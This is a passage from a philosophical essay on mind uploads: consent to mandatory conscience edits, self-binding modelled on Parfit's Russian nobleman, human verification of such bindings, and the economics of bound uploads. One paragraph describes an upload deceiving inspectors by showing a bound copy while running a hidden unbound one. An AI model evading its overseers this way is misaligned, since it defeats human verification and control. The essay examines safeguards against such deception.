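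Making an edit a condition of uploading would at least let people refuse. How free they would be to refuse depends on the alternative to uploading. Dearnaley expects that nobody would upload into second-class citizenship, except perhaps as the only way to avoid dying, and many of the first volunteers might be dying. We accept consent to surgery from people who will die without it, but that surgery is meant to help the patient, whereas this edit would mainly protect other people. Bradley and Saad point out that we ask for much stronger evidence of consent when someone gives a kidney to a stranger.

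It would be fairer to require modification only for uploads who want to make copies of themselves or run fast. Dearnaley lists modification as one possible condition for using the new abilities, so a dying person could still upload unedited and live as one copy at human speed. Similarly, people who want to fly passengers have to accept checks that pedestrians don't.

This version might also survive competition, which would otherwise favour uploads that avoided the edit. If only edited uploads could legally copy themselves, they would soon outnumber the rest, provided inspectors could find illegal copies. Inspectors could compare an upload with an approved edited state on the day of her scan. But her mind would change with experience, so they would need a way to recognise the edit after her mind no longer matched that state.

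An upload might also bind herself. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade once he is rich, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to.

An upload could do much the same before she gained power. She could make her conscience impossible to edit unless an earlier saved version of her agreed, or divide the key to her copying software among several humans. She could also edit herself to find robbing weaker people as unthinkable as most of us find murder. Harris would have less reason to object, because the upload would be using her freedom to decide what kind of person to be. Wolf might be satisfied too, since the upload could bind herself on this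 one matter without changing her sense of humour.

Even so, the nobleman's wife is in a difficult position when her husband, now middle-aged, begs her to release him. It could be worse for an upload, because a promise she made at thirty might bind her for a thousand years, even after she had learned things that would have stopped her from making it. A rule that let her loosen the binding slowly, after a wait measured by the human calendar and with the agreement of some humans, would allow for honest second thoughts. It would also give those humans time to ask why she wanted to loosen it.

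Humans would find it hard to check that she had bound herself. She could show inspectors one bound copy and keep an unbound one on a computer they didn't know about. A public register of every machine large enough to run an upload would help, and an honest upload would have reason to support it, because without it nobody could tell whether she was lying.

She would also need to earn a living. Suppose the binding makes her refuse deals worth 3 percent of her income, and human customers pay bound uploads 10 percent more. She breaks even if humans provide 30 percent of her income. If they provide only 1 percent, she loses 2.9 percent overall, and in a crowded market, unbound rivals could replace her.

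She would attract more customers by promising to protect everyone weaker than herself, whether human or upload. Most uploads would have reason to fear stronger uploads, so they might pay for that protection too. If all her customers, human and uploaded, paid 4 percent more for it, she would earn more than her unbound rivals even after humans had become a tiny part of the economy.
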